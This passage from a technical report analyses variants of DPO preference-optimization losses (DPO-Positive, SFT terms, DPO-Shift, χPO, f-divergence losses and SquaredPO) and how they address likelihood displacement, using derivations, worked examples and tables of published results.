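Pal and colleagues, who had linked displacement to pairs that differ by only a few edits, proposed DPO-Positive. Write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses, so that the margin is $h = h_w - h_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h - \lambda \max(0, -h_w)\big)\Big)$$

The extra term is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. Otherwise, it subtracts λ times the shortfall from the margin, so the expression inside the outer brackets becomes $(1+\lambda)h_w - h_l$. The upward push on the preferred response is then $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. In the example above, λ = 0.2 would be just enough to keep the preferred response from becoming any less likely.

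The worked example from the start of the report shows how this differs from adding an SFT term. The table uses β = 0.1 and λ = 5. The SFT term is the preferred response's negative log-probability divided by its length, which is 20 tokens here.

| | Preferred log-ratio | Dispreferred log-ratio | DPO | DPO-Positive | DPO + SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.693 |
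| Trained model | +3 | −7 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 2.163 |
| Trained model, both minus 2 | +1 | −9 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 2.263 |
| Trained model, both minus 5 | −2 | −12 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 2.413 |

When the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both drop by 5, plain DPO's loss stays the same, while the losses of DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term rise. When both drop by only 2, DPO-Positive's loss also stays the same, because the preferred response is still above its reference probability. The SFT term rises in proportion to the drop in both cases.

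The gradients differ in the same way. In the bottom row, DPO pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down, each with a weight of 0.027. DPO-Positive pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 0.30 and the dispreferred one down with 0.05. The SFT term adds a constant 0.05 to DPO's upward weight of 0.027, for a total of 0.077 in all three trained rows.

DPO-Positive penalizes the model when the preferred response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. If the reference model gives a good answer very little probability, the penalty only discourages that probability from falling even lower. The penalty also depends on the probability of the whole response, so a large gain on one token can offset losses on many others. It does not limit how far the probability of the dispreferred response can fall, and the loss still has no minimum at a finite margin.

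### An SFT term on the preferred response

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the SFT term to train a model on mathematics and science questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+SFT}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred response in tokens, and α sets the strength of the term. The weight of the upward push becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) + \alpha/|y_w|$. The DPO part shrinks as the margin grows, but the SFT part stays constant, so the balance shifts towards the preferred response during training. For a response of 100 tokens with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the ratio of the upward to the downward weight starts at 1.2. It reaches 2 at a margin of 22 and 11 at a margin of 46.

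Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and sampled 20 to 30 solutions to each training problem. Each pair contained one solution with the correct final answer and one with a wrong answer. They chose α = 1 after trying four values. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training on GSM8K (grade-school math), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MATH (competition problems).

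| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the correct solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Removing the SFT term lowers accuracy by 11.3 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 on MATH. Running SFT before DPO is not a substitute for the term. On GSM8K, the log-probability of correct solutions fell during DPO without the term, especially after SFT, and rose during DPO with it. Three more rounds of training, each with new pairs from the latest model, raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%.

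Preventing displacement cannot fully explain these gains. The SFT term also helped on ARC-Challenge and MATH, where the correct solutions' log-probability barely rose during plain DPO, but Pang and colleagues do not report a fall like the one on GSM8K. On MATH, SFT alone produces 4.3 points of the combined method's 5.2-point gain, so much of the benefit there may come from imitating correct solutions.

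The term that pushes down the rejected response matters too. When Pang and colleagues trained on correct GSM8K solutions with SFT alone, the likelihood of incorrect solutions rose almost as much as that of correct ones. This is the same spillover as in displacement, but upward instead of downward. The combined loss made the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

A strong SFT term can make that upward spillover dominate again. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) combines a similar term with a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. In experiments by Chen, Wu and colleagues, its weights were often at or beyond the upper edge of the disentanglement band, and both the preferred and rejected responses became more likely. A trainer therefore has to tune α, and the best value depends on response length, β and how similar the pairs are.

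Pang and colleagues also limit their claim to data sampled from the model itself, where both responses start out fairly likely. They say it is unclear whether the added term is needed for pairs from other models. The term stopped refusal rates from falling in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, but those pairs also came from the model being trained.

### The SFT term as protection against a wrong reward

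Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for the SFT term. Because a finite set of labels leaves most rewards undetermined, they choose the model that does best under an unfavorable reward function. For one prompt, the idea can be written as

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{r}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \nu}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

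$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward $r$ fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, η is a weight, and ν is a baseline distribution, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. The minimization over $r$ selects a reward that fits the labels but scores the model's own responses low relative to the baseline. Moving probability to unrated text then brings no benefit, because this reward can score that text as low as the labels allow.

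Three steps turn this into DPO plus an SFT term:

- Under mild conditions, swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum does not change the solution, so the best model can be found separately for each reward.
- By the result behind DPO, the best value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is $\beta \log Z$, which leaves $\beta \log Z - \mathbb{E}_\nu[r]$ inside the brackets.
- Replacing $r$ with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ cancels $\log Z$ and turns $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ into the DPO loss.

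What remains, apart from a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \nu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

If ν is the distribution of preferred responses, the added part is an SFT term with α = ηβ. This derivation does not divide by length, so it does not exactly match the loss Pang and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues point out that the SFT term changes both the direction and size of DPO's gradient on each example, while β changes only its size.

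Their illustration resembles Xu and colleagues' three-response example. The responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the training data contain one comparison, in which $a$ was preferred to $b$. Plain DPO can again move probability to $c$, which is absent from the comparison and is the worst of the three. Adding $-\log \pi(a)$ to the loss leaves a single solution, with all the probability on $a$.

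The solution would be the same if $c$ were the best response. The method is cautious by design, and its guarantee has the same limit. Given $N$ comparisons, the true reward of the learned model falls short of any chosen comparison model's by at most the order of

$$C^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}} / N}$$

up to logarithmic factors. $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures the complexity of the allowed reward functions. The coverage constant $C$ is small when the dataset covers the responses that the comparison model tends to write, and large when it does not. If $C$ doubles, the same bound requires 16 times as many comparisons.

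This assumption is weaker than the full coverage required by the uniqueness proof for IPO, since the dataset only has to cover one good model's responses. But the theorem guarantees little when the best responses are unlike any in the data. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is among the allowed functions, and that training finds the exact optimum. Liu and colleagues report that the method beat DPO on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 when they trained models using the recipes for two Zephyr chat models.

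### What the SFT term does not protect

In Yuan's study of company-filing tasks, described earlier, accuracy on the routing task fell by 30 points although an SFT term kept the preferred responses likely. The table shows how the routing errors developed across intermediate checkpoints, with values averaged over eight seeds. The implicit reward gap in the table is β times the length-normalized margin.

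| Implicit reward gap | Correct label | Wrong label | Not a valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before DPO) | 93.8% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 25.8% | 10.6% |

Accuracy had already dropped by almost 9 points at the first checkpoint, after 20 of the 180 training steps. Midway through training, the model often invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Accuracy partly recovered because the model later invented fewer labels, even though it kept choosing more valid labels that were wrong for the question.

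By the end, the dispreferred responses' average log-probability per token had fallen by about 14, which makes each token about a million times less likely on average. The SFT term does not limit this fall. Yuan measured this on the 4-bit version of the model used for training. On the unquantized model, the implicit reward gap was less than half as large, so the gap's absolute size depends heavily on numerical precision.

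The downward push may not have caused the routing loss. The SFT term trained the model mostly on long answers, which could also explain the loss, and we can't distinguish the two explanations without a run that omits that term.

The study also shows that strict scoring can make accuracy appear to fall. At the third checkpoint, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching. Most of the errors were answers such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 98.8% when these were counted as correct. The tool-calling errors, however, were real. In 35 of the 45 cases where DPO training turned a correct call into a wrong one, the model chose the right function but the wrong company's stock symbol.

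### A separate target for each response

A loss can also give each response its own target. *Cal-DPO* (2024) observes that DPO keeps responses in the right order while their absolute likelihoods fall. According to Yuan's summary, the method calibrates the implicit rewards so that the preferred response's reward does not decline.

A simple way to set such targets is to add two squared penalties to the DPO loss:

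$$\Big(h_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(h_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, this pulls the preferred response's log-ratio towards +5 and the dispreferred one's towards −5. For the trained model in the worked example, with log-ratios of +3 and −7, the squared penalties add up to 8. If both log-probabilities drop by 5, the total rises to 98, but IPO's squared loss does not change because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

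Uniform targets still don't suit every pair. A short answer with a reference probability above 0.7% cannot reach a log-ratio of +5, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. The targets also apply only to the two responses in the pair, so they don't directly constrain the probability of other text.

Raising the preferred response is not always desirable, so with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), trainers choose between two losses depending on the quality of the data. In terms of the implicit rewards $s_w$ and $s_l$, they are

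$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

APO-zero is meant for preferred responses that are better than the model's own. It raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, each with a weight that depends only on that response's implicit reward. APO-down is meant for preferred responses that are worse than the model's own. At first it lowers only the dispreferred response's likelihood, but once a gap opens between the two responses, it lowers the preferred response's likelihood as well.

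The loss determines whether each response's likelihood is pushed up or down, but shared parameters can still change the outcome. At the start of training, APO-zero gives both pushes the same weight, so its first step on a pair goes in the same direction as DPO's and can also lower the preferred response's likelihood. Each response's weight then shrinks as its implicit reward moves away from zero in either direction. At $s_w = -3$, the preferred response's weight is less than a fifth of its starting value, so APO-zero does little to bring back a preferred response whose likelihood has already fallen a long way. Trainers also need to know how good their data are compared with the model, which can change as the model improves during training.

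### Weakening the downward push

DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, propose, multiplies the dispreferred response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - f\, h_l)\big)$$

The upward push is then $1/f$ times as strong as the downward one, or 1.05 times at $f = 0.95$. Compared with one step of DPO from the same point, the preferred log-probability ends up higher by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle a,b\rangle$, because the weaker push causes less spillover. The margin changes in proportion to

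$$(1-f)\big(\langle a,b\rangle - \lVert b\rVert^2\big)$$

which is usually negative. DPO-Shift therefore gives up some margin to keep the preferred response likelier.

Yang and colleagues checked the signs of both quantities on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, using a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. The quantity that governs the preferred response was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the quantity that governs the margin was negative for 81.7%. So for more than a quarter of the pairs, pushing down the dispreferred response helped raise the likelihood of the preferred one, and weakening that push works against the method's aim.

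Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B were trained with ten fixed values of $f$ and six schedules that changed $f$ during training. GPT-4o then scored the models' MT-Bench answers out of 10.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
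| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Only 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and only 3 did for Qwen, and the best setting differed between the models. With 16 settings tried on each model, some would probably beat DPO by chance.

The effect on likelihood is much clearer. At $f = 0.95$, DPO-Shift's perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so DPO-Shift's log-probability was about 1.4 higher per token. This confirms only that the method raises the likelihood of preferred responses, as it was designed to, although Yang and colleagues treat it as a sign of better quality. At the same $f$, DPO-Shift's MT-Bench score was slightly lower than DPO's for Llama and the same for Qwen.

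They also had a language model compare DPO-Shift's answers with DPO's, and DPO-Shift won consistently when $f$ was close to 1. But they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favors a method that keeps the preferred responses likely. They did not compare DPO-Shift with any other variant of DPO.

The protection is also weak when $f$ is near 1. In the worked example, lowering both log-probabilities by 5 raises the loss at $f = 0.95$ only from 0.323 to 0.330. At this value, the preferred response can still lose probability while the loss falls, if the dispreferred one's log-probability falls at least 1.06 times as far. Raising $f$ above 1 is dangerous, and at $f = 1.05$ Llama soon produced unreadable text.

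Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, adapt the idea to models that process both images and text. Such models can describe objects that are not in the picture, and preferred and dispreferred descriptions often share many correct words. Their method, asymmetric constrained preference optimization, replaces the fixed $f$ with

$$\hat f = \frac{s_w - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{s_l}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1 and treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Once the gap between the implicit rewards exceeds a target proportional to the combined length of the two responses, $\hat f$ shrinks and the downward push weakens.

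The ACPO experiments used InternVL3 models trained on 320,000 preference pairs. On POPE, a test of whether a model claims to see absent objects, the 14B model's score fell from 88.5 to 86.9 with DPO and rose to 89.2 with ACPO. DPO-Shift reached 89.0, so ACPO's adaptive factor added little there. It made a larger difference on the 8B model, where ACPO scored 89.3 and DPO-Shift scored 86.9.

Under DPO, the preferred responses' implicit reward rose and then dropped to about +2, while ACPO kept it near +10. Because both values are above the starting value of zero, the training curves do not show displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. Huang and colleagues used a private dataset, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

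### Setting the balance during training

Chen, Wu and colleagues' own remedy, reward calibration, adjusts the balance as training proceeds instead of fixing it in advance. It aims for the middle of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale, where

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{\lVert b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

The method multiplies one response's gradient by a correction factor and divides the other's by the same factor. The value of the loss stays the same, and the method works with losses other than DPO's. On a single pair, a small step with these weights always makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

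In the example with gradients of length 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, a DPO step changes the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses by −0.8 and −4.2. With reward calibration, the changes are +0.98 and −1.47. The margin grows by 2.45 instead of 3.4, so this method also increases the margin less than DPO does.

Measuring the full gradients for every pair would take a lot of compute. Chen, Wu and colleagues instead estimate the gradients' lengths from the model's output layer, or from the last trainable layers when they train only a small set of added weights, and smooth the estimates over recent steps. On Mistral-7B, this increased training time from about 11 hours to 11.4. But a smoothed ratio cannot be exactly right for each pair, and the calculation ignores how one pair affects another.

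The benchmark results vary widely between models. The averages below cover six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CPO | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is measured against an odd result without calibration. The uncalibrated model scored 22.7% on ARC, about what guessing among four options would give, yet its 37.6% on GSM8K matched the models that trained normally. A model trained with an unrelated loss, DDRO, had identical scores on ARC and two other benchmarks but 0% on GSM8K. This pattern suggests a failed run or an evaluation error more than ordinary displacement. The half-point gain on Qwen2.5-7B is within the statistical error of several individual benchmarks.

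The likelihood curves are better evidence for the method. On Pythia 2.8B, plain DPO often made both responses less likely. With calibration, the likelihood of the preferred response more often held steady while that of the dispreferred response fell, usually after a short initial phase. Calibration also raised DPO's average over four benchmarks from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on how strongly the researchers smoothed the estimates. It changed little for losses that already kept the preferred response likely.

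## Can a different penalty for leaving the reference model stop the drift?

The logarithm in DPO's loss comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, so a different penalty gives a different loss. Models trained with some of these losses degrade much less than DPO models in long or weakly regularized runs. But most of these losses still use only the two responses in each pair, so they don't directly limit the probability of other text.

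### From a divergence to a loss

Let $t = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The log-ratio used so far is $\log t$. An f-divergence measures the distance between the two models with a function $f$ of this ratio, where $f(1) = 0$:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

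Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, repeat DPO's derivation with a general $f$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so $r - \beta f'(t)$ has the same value for both. The reward gap is then a difference of two derivatives, and the Bradley-Terry model turns it into the f-DPO loss:

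$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

For the KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss.

The derivation fails if the optimum gives a response zero probability, because the two sides need not be equal there. For the functions Wang and colleagues consider, the optimum cannot give a response zero probability if $f'(t)$ falls to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. The chi-squared divergence, with $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, does not meet this condition because its derivative, $t - 1$, never goes below −1.

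The table shows how much $f'$ changes when a response becomes a thousand times more or less likely than under the reference model.

| Divergence | $f'(t)$ | Change at $t = 1000$ | Change at $t = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as in DPO | $\log t + 1$ | +6.9 | −6.9 |
| Forward KL | $-1/t$ | +1.0 | −999 |
| Chi-squared | $t - 1$ | +999 | −1.0 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | $t + \log t$ | +1,006 | −7.9 |

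The KL row shows why the usual penalty is weak. At β = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in a response's probability raises its implicit reward by only 0.69, so even a moderate reward gap allows a very large change in probability.

Wang and colleagues wanted more varied outputs, so they compared divergences by accuracy and diversity. With Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH data, the usual KL divergence had the highest accuracy (67.2%) and the lowest entropy (12.25). Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's samples instead of the trained model's, had an accuracy of 54.3% and an entropy of 13.01. They also prove that the divergence limits how far a model's calibration error can exceed the reference model's. If the KL divergence is $D$ on every prompt, the limit is $2\sqrt{2D}$. This reaches 1, the largest possible error, at a divergence of only 0.125, so the guarantee is of little use for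 models that have moved far from the reference.

The choice of $f$ also affects the balance between the upward and downward pushes, because the push on each response is multiplied by $t f''(t)$, the derivative of $f'(t)$ with respect to $\log t$. Both ratios equal 1 at the start of training, so for every smooth $f$, as with APO-zero, the first step on a pair goes in the same direction as DPO's.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

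*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes χ²-preference optimization (χPO), which adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence because the chi-squared term limits how much a reward model's errors can matter after training.

Suppose a reward model has error $e(y)$ on response $y$. Preference data sampled from the reference model keep this error small on average over the reference model's responses. The trained model writes different responses, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds its average error:

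$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[t\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t^2] = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer one time in a thousand, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1 but is right about everything else. The reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers is only 0.001. If a trained model gives this answer half the time, the reward model's average error on the trained model's answers is 0.5. The bound is 0.5003, which is almost exact. The chi-squared divergence is 125 and the KL divergence is 2.8. If the answer were a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the chi-squared divergence would be about 125,000, but the KL divergence would be only 6.2.

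A chi-squared penalty is therefore largest when the model moves to responses whose rewards are poorly supported by the data. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism, which means discounting an option when there is little evidence about it, even if its estimated reward is high.

The KL part stays in because it keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. The combined derivative is $\phi(t) = t + \log t$, and the loss is

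$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(t_w) - \beta\phi(t_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the clip keeps the gap in brackets between $-2R$ and $2R$. In code, this is a small change to DPO.

The optimal model for a given reward changes much more. The largest factor by which it can raise a response's probability grows in proportion to $R/\beta$ instead of exponentially.

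| $R/\beta$ | Largest increase with KL | Largest increase with χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 148 times | 6 times |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 11 times |
| 20 | 485 million times | 21 times |

An 11-fold increase in the probability of a 200-token answer raises each token's probability by only about 1.2% on average, so χPO may need a much smaller β than DPO to change long answers noticeably.

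### What happens to answers missing from the data

The χPO paper's four-response example, cited earlier for the argument that DPO needs a large β, shows the effect of pessimism. The reference model gives $a_0$, which has a middling reward of 0.5, half the time. Two other answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, are rare. One is excellent and the other worthless, but the learner doesn't know which. With ten pairs sampled from the reference model, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then fit equally well with either one being excellent, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows this case for β = 0.1.

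| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO moves nearly all its probability to a worthless answer that no rater saw, and $a_0$, the best answer in the data, becomes much less likely. χPO makes $a_0$ more likely, even with the same wrong reward estimate. Some of the difference comes from using the same β for both methods, since DPO reaches an average reward of 0.33 at β = 0.5. χPO's theoretical advantage is on larger datasets, where DPO improves far more slowly even with its best β. The paper shows that adding an SFT term to DPO also fails on a version of this problem.

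The example selects the best reward from a fixed set rather than following gradient descent. In training, χPO's loss multiplies the push on each response by $1 + t$. With the earlier worked example's log-ratios of +3 (preferred) and −7 (dispreferred), the upward push is 21 times as strong as the downward one. If both log-probabilities drop by 5, it is only 1.1 times as strong. So χPO adds a strong upward push to a preferred response that has gained probability, but behaves almost like DPO once that response has lost a lot.

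### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem compares the model that χPO learns, $\hat\pi$, with any other model $\pi'$ the trainer might hope to match. With $n$ pairs and a suitable β, the gap in average true reward $J$ is at most of order

$$J(\pi') - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\left[\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

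$|\Pi|$ is the number of models the learner can choose from, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $V$ is a limit on the gaps between implicit rewards. $C$ plays the same role as the coverage constant in Liu and colleagues' guarantee. A model that writes only the best tenth of the reference model's answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, has $C = 10$. A model that always writes the same answer, which the reference model writes one time in a million, has $C = 1{,}000{,}000$.

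Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered model in the class, even when the trainer only wants to match a well-covered one. To remove that dependence, the χPO theorem assumes that:

- both responses in each pair are samples from the reference model
- labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R$
- the class of models contains the optimum of the penalized objective
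- training finds the best fit to the data

The limit on rewards excludes completely certain preferences, which are the ones that caused the infinite margins in DPO. With $R = 5$, which allows preferences of up to 99.3%, the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000, so the bound is far too loose to indicate how many pairs a real run needs. This kind of guarantee also requires the Bradley-Terry assumption. For general preferences, the paper constructs two problems that no method can tell apart well enough from the data, so every method stays a fixed distance from the best solution on at least one of them, however many pairs it has.

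### How χPO performs in training

The experiments in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* use Pythia 1B and the Reddit summarization task. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against a baseline, and each result is an average over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
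| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Both methods do best at the same setting, where the 0.7-point difference between them is smaller than the standard error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small, but it does not prevent all the damage. Training for four epochs at β = 0.05 still lowers its score by more than 8 points.

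At the same β, χPO also stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence. But χPO adds a second penalty with the same coefficient, so the comparison partly measures the effect of a stronger penalty, much as the comparison with IPO does. A fairer test would compare win rates at equal KL divergence. The experiment does show that χPO is less sensitive to a poor choice of β, which is useful to trainers who can only do a few trial runs.

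### A penalty on seen responses alone

Changing the penalty offers limited reassurance because the resulting loss may not enforce it on every response. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano and colleagues prove that two quite different objectives lead to the same loss. One applies the penalty to all responses, while the other applies it only to responses in the preference data, so the model can move probability to unseen text without penalty.

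Both objectives give the same loss because the derivation uses only the balance between two seen responses, $r(y_w) - \beta f'(t_w) = r(y_l) - \beta f'(t_l)$, which is the same under both. This result adds to the null-space argument described earlier by showing that the same loss follows from an objective that never restrains unseen text.

Suppose $f$ is lowest at $t = c$, where $c \le 1$, and some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every seen one. They next show that the optimum of the second objective then gives each seen response at most $c$ times its reference probability. If a seen response had more than that, moving the excess to the best unseen response would reduce the penalty without lowering the reward. For $f(t) = t \log t$, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37.

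An example with four responses and β = 1 illustrates the difference. The preferred response and the first unseen one each have a reward of 1, and the other two each have a reward of 0.

| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unseen, reward 1 | Unseen, reward 0 | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.693 |
| Penalty on all responses | 0.535 | 0.148 | 0.268 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
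| Penalty on seen responses only | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.812 | 0 | 0.313 |

The models in the second and third rows have the same DPO loss, but the preferred response gains probability in the second row and loses almost two thirds of its probability in the third.

The assumption about a good unseen response is mild, because a dataset usually contains only two of the practically unlimited responses to a prompt. But the theorem describes an optimum of one objective that leads to the DPO loss, not the point that DPO training reaches. The bound is also small, since a factor of $1/e$ lowers a log-probability by only 1, whereas the average falls in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment were 48 and 59.

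### Two conditions on the penalty

From these results, Pipano and colleagues derive two conditions for choosing $f$. The first is that $f'(t)$ must fall to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. If $f'$ has a limit there, this is exactly what f-DPO requires, so $f$ does not need the convexity that Wang and colleagues assumed. The second is that $f$ should have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. They call such functions displacement-resistant, because their theorem no longer implies that seen responses fall below their reference probability.

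Under the second condition, DPO is the most prone to displacement because its penalty function has its lowest point at 0.37. χPO is next, at 0.57, and a function with its lowest point at 1 should be safer than either.

A short check that does not come from the paper shows a problem with this ranking. Take any valid $f$ and add a straight line through $t = 1$:

$$f_k(t) = f(t) + k(t-1), \qquad f_k'(t) = f'(t) + k$$

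The constant $k$ cancels in the difference $f'(t_w) - f'(t_l)$, so the loss does not change. Neither does the divergence over all responses, because probabilities sum to one under both models and the added terms cancel. The first condition still holds, but the lowest point moves.

DPO's loss can come from $f(t) = t \log t + k(t-1)$ with different values of $k$. The lowest point of $f$ is at $e^{-1-k}$, which is 0.37 for $k = 0$, 1 for $k = -1$ and 2.7 for $k = -2$. Some functions that give DPO's loss therefore meet the second condition, and others fail it. Wang and colleagues' table of divergences contains two of these versions. Its KL entry has the derivative $\log t + 1$, while the derivative of the α-divergence approaches $\log t$ in the limit where the divergence becomes KL.

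Adding the line does change the objective that penalizes only seen responses, because the ratios of those responses need not average to 1. With $k = -1$, the optimum in the example above gives the preferred response 0.400, the dispreferred one 0.110 and the good unseen response 0.490. The preferred response now keeps exactly its reference probability, but the DPO loss is still 0.313. The theorem is correct for each $f$, but its bound depends on which $f$ we use to express the same loss. We therefore cannot distinguish a safe loss from an unsafe one by the lowest point of $f$ alone.

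The paper and its appendices do not discuss this shift. Pipano and colleagues say they have proved that the second condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. The shift also weakens the claim of necessity, at least as a claim about a loss, because the same loss can meet the condition or fail it.

### SquaredPO

To try out their conditions, Pipano and colleagues chose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is not convex and has its lowest point at 1. Its derivative is $\log t / t$, which gives the SquaredPO loss:

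$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)$$

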